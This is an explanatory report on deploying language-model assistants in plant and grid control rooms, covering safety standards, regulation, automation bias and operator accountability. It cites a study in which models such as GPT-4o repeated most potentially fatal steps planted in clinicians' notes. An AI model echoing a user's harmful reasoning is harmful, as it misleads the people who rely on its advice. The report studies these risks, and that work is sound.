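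Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers the subject most broadly but has the least legal force. Its September 2025 publication, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, includes chapters on preparing regulators, human factors and matching scrutiny to risk, and counts language models among the newer capabilities. The agency describes its recommendations as expert opinion, not the consensus of its member states, so a plant could use them to prepare a safety case but not to replace one.

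The NRC is also working with French and German partners on a method for using language software in regulators' own oversight work, for instance to classify event reports. Experts keep the final judgement here too.

### "Almost certainly should not"

The bluntest official statement on language models comes from outside the nuclear industry, in guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with seven other bodies, including the FBI and the British, Canadian and German cyber agencies. In a table of risks, the agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

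The guidance is advice to owners and operators, not a regulation. "Safety" here means functional safety, the prevention of physical harm by equipment. The sentence is about making decisions, so it doesn't literally cover a copilot that informs an operator who then decides. But if a crew accepts nearly every recommendation, the model is effectively making the decisions. The agencies' reason also applies to copilots, because a model can hallucinate and give operators false information on which to base their decisions.

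The agencies also describe where different kinds of AI usually run in a company's networks. They use the Purdue model, which numbers network layers from field devices (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5).

| Level | Equipment | Typical AI, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Sensors, valves, local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
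| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, perhaps using exported plant data |

This describes common practice and doesn't forbid a language model at level 2 or 3. Some of the grid projects have moved far from that practice. GridCompanion reads from control room software, and SEA-IT is meant to take in alarms as they arrive. Moving the model to a business network would protect the plant against intruders but not against bad advice, because an operator can act on an answer from any computer.

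Much of the agencies' other advice would suit a copilot. They prefer systems that push data out of the plant's network rather than systems that let the AI access the network. They want a person in the loop before AI takes active control, logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people, and thresholds at which the plant goes back to working without the AI. They recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. They also want vendors to tell customers about signs that a product can give improper advice, and to let customers switch AI features off.

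Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. Nine alarm rules were enough to keep Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant running.

The agencies add that AI may not meet the safety certifications that plants need, and that most international AI standards are designed for office computing. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out a plan by the US standards institute, NIST, to bring its voluntary AI risk framework closer to plant needs by extending it to operational technology and industrial control systems.

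### Functional safety standards

Engineers already have numerical targets for the protection system. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both are voluntary, but regulators commonly treat them as good practice. The standards rank safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For equipment that rarely has to act, each level sets a range for the average probability that it fails when the plant needs it. The last column uses the 3/n rule to give the number of independent trials without a failure that would support the upper end of each range with 95 percent confidence.

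| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | About 30,000 |

On these numbers alone, a model that is right 94 percent of the time would qualify for SIL 1. But the standards also require evidence that the developers specified, designed and tested the software systematically. A plant that buys a language model from another company can't supply this evidence for the model's training, and can't trace an output to a requirement. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also advises against using "artificial intelligence" to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That advice was aimed at much older techniques, but it gives an assessor one more reason to refuse approval.

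A copilot is normally outside the protection system, so it needs no safety integrity level (SIL). It can still weaken a protective measure that the plant relies on. Suppose a hazard study assumes that an operator will respond correctly to a certain alarm nine times out of ten, which cuts the risk tenfold. If a copilot filters the alarms and hides this one a tenth of the time, the operator responds correctly in only 81 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9). The risk then falls about fivefold instead of tenfold, even though the alarm and the protection system are unchanged.

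OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires chemical plants that handle large amounts of hazardous material to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them. A plant will review an assistant under this rule only if somebody there recognises that installing it is such a change.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, directly addresses AI in functional safety. It distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function, AI that engineers use to develop one, AI that could affect one indirectly, and AI with no influence on it. It also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards can cover it, could cover it with extra measures, or cannot yet cover it. The alarm filter would fall under indirect influence, and a large language model looks closest to the third class. The report contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have started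 work on a follow-up technical specification, 22440.

### The grid and the 15-minute test

In November 2024 the grid reliability body NERC published a nonbinding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. NERC's reliability standards, which bind grid companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, require certified operators in the main control room positions, and no provision in them lets software replace an operator.

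The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cyber security, matter most for the software itself. FERC describes them as results-based, leaving each company to choose its own technology. Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the standards since 2013, points out in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that they contain nothing for or against AI. He attributes this to NERC having drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important.

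The strictest requirements apply to systems that could harm the grid within 15 minutes if they failed or someone misused them. Alrich argues that a language model advising an authorised person has no such effect, because the person decides, so none of the requirements apply to it. He would never let an AI agent control grid equipment, and he rejects a suggestion that agents should get access by the same route as employees, who need training and a background check. He writes that nobody can audit a language model or be sure that a fix will hold.

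Alrich's reading is his own, not NERC's. It fits the nightly outage report that Genie writes for the California ISO, which analysts review before the outages begin. It fits SEA-IT less well, because an operator could approve a redispatch by typing one letter, and power stations might change their output minutes later. NERC's guidance on which systems are in scope also includes awareness of the grid's current state among the functions that matter. If operators came to depend on an assistant's summary to notice an overload, an auditor could reasonably decide that the assistant's failure would affect the grid within 15 minutes.

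A company whose assistant is in scope would have to record the assistant's software versions, authorise every change, including model updates, and check that the change has not weakened security. Because the check concerns security controls, a secure assistant that gives bad advice could pass it. Even when the assistant is out of scope, the standards require companies to protect sensitive information about grid control systems, which limits what they may send to a model on someone else's servers.

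Buchanan (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, reports that NERC has since reviewed whether the CIP standards keep up with new risks, with AI among the topics. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) prioritises stronger log-ins, basic security housekeeping and the protection of data on public networks. None of its headline recommendations is about AI. NERC also found that most of the technology that now runs the grid falls outside the standards' medium and high impact categories. A small generating company could therefore connect an assistant to its controls under much lighter rules than a large control centre could.

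The changes under way mostly concern where software runs. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards that deal with virtual machines. NERC is also considering a "100-series" of standards for cloud services. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that companies could choose the old or the new series for each system. Under the new series, they would have to show that they meet a security objective, such as limiting access to the people who need it, instead of applying a prescribed control to each piece of hardware.

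NERC's new series of standards could make cloud-hosted models practical where the present standards do not. A company would then depend on the provider for much of its compliance evidence, and Morgan Lewis expects contracts to cover logs, audits and notice of changes. Notice of changes would be especially useful for a language model. NERC hopes to finish the series by the end of 2027 but had no draft text in April 2026.

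### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only binding law among these texts that specifically regulates AI in critical infrastructure. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

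The preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to work, and gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. An assistant that warns gas network operators of dangerous pressures would probably qualify, while one that finds maintenance records would not. A copilot that recommends actions is harder to classify, and much depends on what its maker says it is for. Systems that pose no significant risk are also exempt, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A maker that relies on this exemption has to document why it applies.

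High-risk status would bring duties that fit copilots well. Makers would have to manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. The article on oversight also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone did little to protect the students Skitka studied.

Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, but an AI system in one may still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an outside assessment under other EU laws.

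The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the infrastructure category and 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Many published summaries still give the original dates, so the current consolidated text is a more reliable source for anyone planning an installation.

### Do language models need rules of their own?

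The case for relying on existing rules is that they regulate what a system does, which changes much less than the technology. The warning about AI in IEC 61508 shows how a rule that names a technique can age. A regulation about language models written around GPT-4 would already look dated, and the 100-series shows how long even a high-priority change can take. Existing rules also deal well with the lowest-risk and highest-risk uses, since a plant needs no new law to let an engineer search an archive or to stop a chatbot from opening a relief valve.

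The opposing case is strongest for diagnosis and recommendations. Rules based on function depend on what a system can do to equipment, and an adviser can do nothing to equipment directly. Its errors reach the plant through a person, whom the rules count as a safeguard. Alrich relies on the same safeguard when he argues that advice poses no security problem for the grid unless operators are naive enough to follow it blindly. Yet training and other instruments did not stop the pilots who shut down healthy engines. American medical regulators consider whether the professional has the time and information to check the advice, but neither 50.59 nor the CIP standards contain an equivalent test.

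Language models are harder to test than older software. An inspector applying a general requirement to test software has no agreed way to decide how many test questions are enough or which updates require retesting.

These arguments support specific guidance more than new legislation. The NRC's working group reached a similar view about AI in general, ranking guidance above both the status quo and new regulations. Guidance is quicker to revise and could make clear that a plant must assess an assistant together with the crew that uses it. The required accuracy would be harder to set without measurements of how licensed crews respond to wrong advice.

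## How should plausible advice that nobody has validated be handled?

An operator who gets a fluent recommendation during a disturbance often can't tell whether it is right and has no time to find out. A blanket rule to refuse or accept such advice would either waste the good answers or leave the decision to the model. But the operator can usually tell whether the crew can undo the action, how long they have to decide, whether the advice matches an independent instrument's reading, and whether an approved procedure covers the action.

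### Reopening an isolated valve

Suppose two cooling circuits remove heat from a chemical reactor. In the morning, the day shift closes and tags the valve on circuit B because its heat exchanger seems to be leaking. In the evening, circuit A weakens and the reactor warms up. The assistant recommends reopening the valve on circuit B and cites a work order that maintenance closed at 3 p.m. If maintenance repaired the leak, this is good advice. But the work order may have covered only an inspection, in which case reopening the valve would let water leak into the reactor.

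| Test | With two minutes | With an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Can the crew undo it? | They can close the valve again but can't remove the water | The same, but they can test for a leak first |
| How long do they have? | Less time than any test of the heat exchanger takes | Enough for a test and a phone call |
| Does an independent instrument agree? | None shows whether the exchanger leaks | A pressure gauge on circuit B can show it |
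| Does a procedure cover it? | Not reopening the valve, but one covers cutting the feed | Yes, if the circuit passes its test and the person in charge releases it |

With two minutes to act, the crew should follow the high-temperature procedure and cut the reactor's feed. They lose some production, but they don't need to know whether the assistant was right. The reactor's thermometers can't help them judge the advice, because the readings would be the same whether or not the exchanger leaked.

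If the crew have an hour, they first agree on a temperature at which they will cut the feed anyway, since the hour is only an estimate. The supervisor phones maintenance while a field operator pressurises circuit B and watches the gauge for 20 minutes. If the pressure holds, the person in charge of the job releases the valve and the crew open it gradually. If the pressure falls, the advice was wrong, and the crew have lost only the time they spent checking it.

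Sometimes no procedure offers a safe alternative, and doing nothing may be the one choice the crew can't undo. They then have to weigh the two possible mistakes. If following right advice gains B compared with the next best option, and following wrong advice costs C, the advice is worth following when its chance p of being right satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose reopening the valve would save $20,000 of production if the assistant's advice is right, but would let water into the reactor and cause $1 million of damage if it is wrong. Following the advice would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 98 percent chance of being right. If the assistant instead recommended starting a standby pump, with the same gain and only $1,000 of wear if the pump was not needed, a 5 percent chance would be enough. Nobody knows the probability that a particular answer is right, but a rough estimate is enough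 when the possible gain and loss differ this much.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A common proposal is for operators to form their own view before they see the assistant's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such designs reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed to reduce bias in a study where 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

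*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order matters, using 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who wrote down their own answers first scored 82 percent, which is not a significant difference. Without the model, physicians scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

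The trial is weaker evidence than it seems against having operators make their own judgment before they see the model's. The model scored 87 percent on its own and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who saw its opinion early mostly saw good advice. Plants want operators to judge first because the model is sometimes wrong, and the trial was not designed to measure what happens then.

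Judging first also doesn't stop the advice from influencing people. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists judged every image alone first but still gave the AI's suggestion an average weight of 0.51. The suggestion influenced them whether it was better or worse than their own estimate.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the model, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model went first. A physician could easily have mistaken this agreement for confirmation.

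Newer models have the same weakness to very different degrees. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, adding a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. With this reasoning added, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting did not fall. The clinician's notes also contained harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of those that experts rated as potentially fatal, and the Gemini model repeated 11 percent.

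Operators should therefore write down their own diagnosis where the assistant can't read it. This is difficult if the assistant has access to the shift log. When the model does see the user's view, Lopez and colleagues found that it helps to tell the model that the clinician is unsure, or to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The second method cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 percent. Rerunning the model can't filter out an error that it makes every time, such as trusting the closed work order.

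### How much friction, and when?

At KAERI, Kang proposes "deliberate cognitive friction", meaning obstacles intended to stop an operator from automatically accepting an AI's output. The main design choice is when the operator sees the AI's conclusion. The type and strength of the friction depend on the state of the plant, the complexity of the information and the time available. As an illustration that does not come from Kang, a display in the valve example might first show the temperature trend, the isolation tag and the work order, and hold back the recommendation until the operator had entered a likely cause. With two minutes left, it might show everything at once, with the approved procedure at the top.

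One objection is that friction takes time. Among the physicians who followed the instructions in the trial by Everett and colleagues, those who judged first took 92 seconds longer per case. That delay hardly matters when the crew has an hour, but it would use up about three quarters of the available time if they had only two minutes.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) supports adjusting the friction to the time available. In the experiment, 393 people read seven documents about a water contamination case and wrote a reasoned decision, in either 10 or 30 minutes. With 10 minutes, people who had GPT-4o for the first third of the time scored 3.80 on average, and people who never had it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and people who had the model from the start also remembered less of the documents.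 People's ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between groups, so they would not have noticed the effect.

The participants were members of the public writing essays, and in the researchers' checks the chatbot never misrepresented a document. The result therefore shows that a sound assistant is most useful when time is short, but not that people in a hurry can cope with a bad one. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's suggestions. For fast events, the plant should do the checking in advance by testing the assistant on those events, limiting what it may recommend and giving crews a procedure that works without it.

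Someone also has to estimate how much time the crew has. If software estimates an hour and the reactor reaches its limit in five minutes, the display will have withheld advice the crew could have used. Operators need a way to see the advice immediately, and the plant should review how often they use it.

Friction can also put operators off using the assistant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. If operators stop using the assistant as a result, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat such underuse as a failure too, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible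 AI*. It makes sense to require extra steps, such as writing down a diagnosis first, for actions that the crew can't undo, but not for simple requests like finding a page in a pump's manual.

### Sources, limits and a traffic light

Another approach is to show the operator the reasons for doubt. Stein wants an AI to present its assumptions, known limits and sensitivity to its inputs as prominently as its conclusion, and to link every finding to the document or fact behind it. He wrote this for engineers who review safety documents with AI and have weeks to follow the links. For the valve, the assistant could state before its recommendation that it relies on a closed work order and has found no record of a pressure test, which a crew can take in within seconds.

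*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Pointing out a missing pressure test meets this condition, but three paragraphs on heat transfer do not. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which a ranked list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Listing several possible causes could have the same effect in a control room, even though it looks cautious.

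A randomised trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning that differed from case to case. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. The treatment group also saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and an accuracy rating for the case at hand, shown as a number and a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

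Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). In the trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudges may have made up about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and compared different groups.

This is the best evidence so far that a display can protect people from a language model's errors, though the interval includes very small effects. The traffic light was more than a "nudge", because it showed physicians which recommendations three other models doubted. The errors were fairly easy for those models to catch, since the researchers had inserted them deliberately and nothing would have led the other models to make the same ones. In a plant, one faulty pressure sensor could cause the same error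 in all four models, and the light would still be green.

Warnings also lose their effect when people see them too often. The physicians saw six cases, while an operator might see thousands of answers a year. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a warning light turns red for 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones, it will turn red 135 times. The advice will be sound in 95 of those cases, so operators will learn that most red lights are false alarms. Another 10 wrong recommendations will still get a green light.

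British guidance on alarms requires each alarm to have a defined response, and the same rule would suit warnings about a copilot's advice. "No pressure test on record" is a useful warning because the operator can ask maintenance about the test, whereas "AI can make mistakes" gives the operator nothing to do.

### A named checker, and work without the assistant

Stein also wants a qualified person to make an initial assessment of findings that matter to safety before seeing the AI's output, though not everywhere, because this takes a lot of resources. In a control room, the supervisor could name one person at the start of each shift who, during a disturbance, would work from the panels without looking at the assistant's screen. Naming the person matters because team members tend to assume that somebody else has checked. A nurse alone with a ventilator has no such colleague, which is a reason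 to let the assistant do less there.

Stein also recommends regularly doing selected work without AI. This maintains people's skills and gives the organisation a baseline for AI-assisted work, but it requires the plant to keep the older tools, data and manual procedures usable. Citing aviation research, Stein reports that training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate failures of the automation than when instructors only warn them that it can fail. A simulator session could therefore include both an assistant that is switched off and one that confidently recommends the wrong valve. Stein presents these controls as lessons from other fields and has not tested them together.

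Bye speculates about going further and mixing good and bad advice, so that operators who knew some of it was bad would have to engage with all of it. Bye concedes that the idea may be too wild.

Planting false advice to test operators is probably a bad idea on a running plant. The assistant might recommend the wrong valve just as a real fault occurs, and operators who know their employer plants false advice have good reason to ignore the assistant altogether. Stein proposes a milder version, in which an organisation occasionally inserts errors into AI output and records how many its reviewers find. This is safe for document reviews if someone removes the errors before anyone acts on them, but control room crews would need to do it on a simulator.

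### Advice that the plant logs but does not show

A plant can test the assistant on live data before operators see any of its advice. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* shows the benefit with a model (not a language model) built to detect blocked kidneys in infants. Its score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, but no clinician saw those predictions. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of hidden results.

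A control room trial would work in much the same way. The software logs each recommendation with the time and the data behind it, and the crew runs the plant as usual. Engineers later work out what was wrong with the plant and mark the advice right or wrong. Marking takes the most work, and hospitals often do too little of it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 such evaluations. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients, and no formal guidelines existed.

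A plant can learn only a limited amount from hidden trials because serious disturbances are rare. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes software that made hidden predictions of how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital, covering 1,052 admissions in six months. A plant might have ten serious disturbances in several years. Even if the assistant got all ten right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Hidden trials are good at finding everyday problems, such as missing data, slow answers and constant false alarms. To test the assistant on serious disturbances, plants would have to pool their results or use simulators.

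A hidden trial also can't show how people respond to the advice, because nobody sees it. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends first hiding the output of a locked model, then testing separately whether showing it improves decisions. At least one supplier of language model software for grid control rooms plans its installations in this order. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a case description from the European electricity industry association, puts "shadow operation" before a pilot with operators and allows about 12 months for the whole project. It gives no error rate from the shadow stage.

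### Limits, records and model changes

A plant can reduce unvalidated advice by limiting which questions the assistant answers, as GE Vernova did with its eight question types. An assistant for the chemical reactor could explain who isolated the valve and why, but decline to say whether to reopen it. The crew would lose little, because those facts are what they need to decide.

The American Nuclear Society reports that participants in the OECD nuclear agency's project wanted other methods to back up the AI in high-stakes decisions. Fixed rules or a physics model could corroborate its output, or the AI could serve only as a second analysis alongside the conventional one. Such rules or models can check some of the advice that would otherwise go unvalidated, within the limits of what they cover.

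The plant also needs to record which recommendations operators accepted, which they refused, and whether each one later proved right. Eurelectric reports that operators accept 70 to 85 percent of the Enline assistant's recommendations, but an acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether operators can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose the advice is right 80 percent of the time. A careful crew that accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong has an acceptance rate of 80 percent, but so does a careless crew that accepts four in five recommendations at random, including 80 percent of the wrong ones.

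Stein would also track how thoroughly people check the advice, how often they disagree with it and how many planted errors they catch. If operators change or reject less of the advice over time, the assistant may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. Planting errors in simulator sessions can help show which has happened.

The records should not feed straight back into the model. The speakers at the panel Khuhro describes wanted operators' feedback to guide later development and advised against blindly updating a control room model in real time. With such updates, a crew that has learned where an assistant is unreliable would have to learn it again without knowing that the model had changed.

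Models on a supplier's servers can change without the plant's knowledge. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, borrows a method from medical laboratories, which regularly test their instruments on known samples. Harada put a fixed set of two-choice questions to ChatGPT 5.4 to see whether its answers could serve as a baseline for later comparison. A plant could run such a set every week. If the answers shifted, it could withdraw the assistant from live use until engineers had repeated the full tests. Little is known about how well organisations do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after installation, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models.

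### Who is responsible for the decision?

Stein argues that whoever approves an AI's finding should be responsible for it and unable to pass that responsibility to the team, the procedure or the AI's good record. Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, and Stein reports that merely complying with a procedure did not give the same protection. In a control room, the responsible person is the operator or supervisor with the authority to act. The grid companies on Khuhro's panel likewise leave final authority with the operator.

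This is fair only if the person has the time and information to check the advice. An operator who had an hour to spare and reopened the valve without a pressure test would have made a poor decision. One who approved the same step in two minutes, on a display that showed the recommendation in large type and the isolation tag in small type, made a mistake that the display's designers helped to cause. Managers choose the assistant, the questions it may answer, the number of people on shift and whether to run a hidden trial, so they are responsible for those choices. Stein similarly argues that, in reviews, a signature at the end of an AI-generated process does not prove that anyone examined the analysis.

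Operators also need protection when they refuse advice. If the crew cuts the feed and the heat exchanger turns out to have been sound, the plant has a visible production loss and a log entry showing that the assistant was right. If the exchanger was leaking, the crew has prevented an accident that nobody will see. Managers who question only the visible losses will teach their crews to accept the next recommendation. Stein proposes that people record their doubts and the alternatives they considered, so that disagreeing with the AI becomes a normal part of work.
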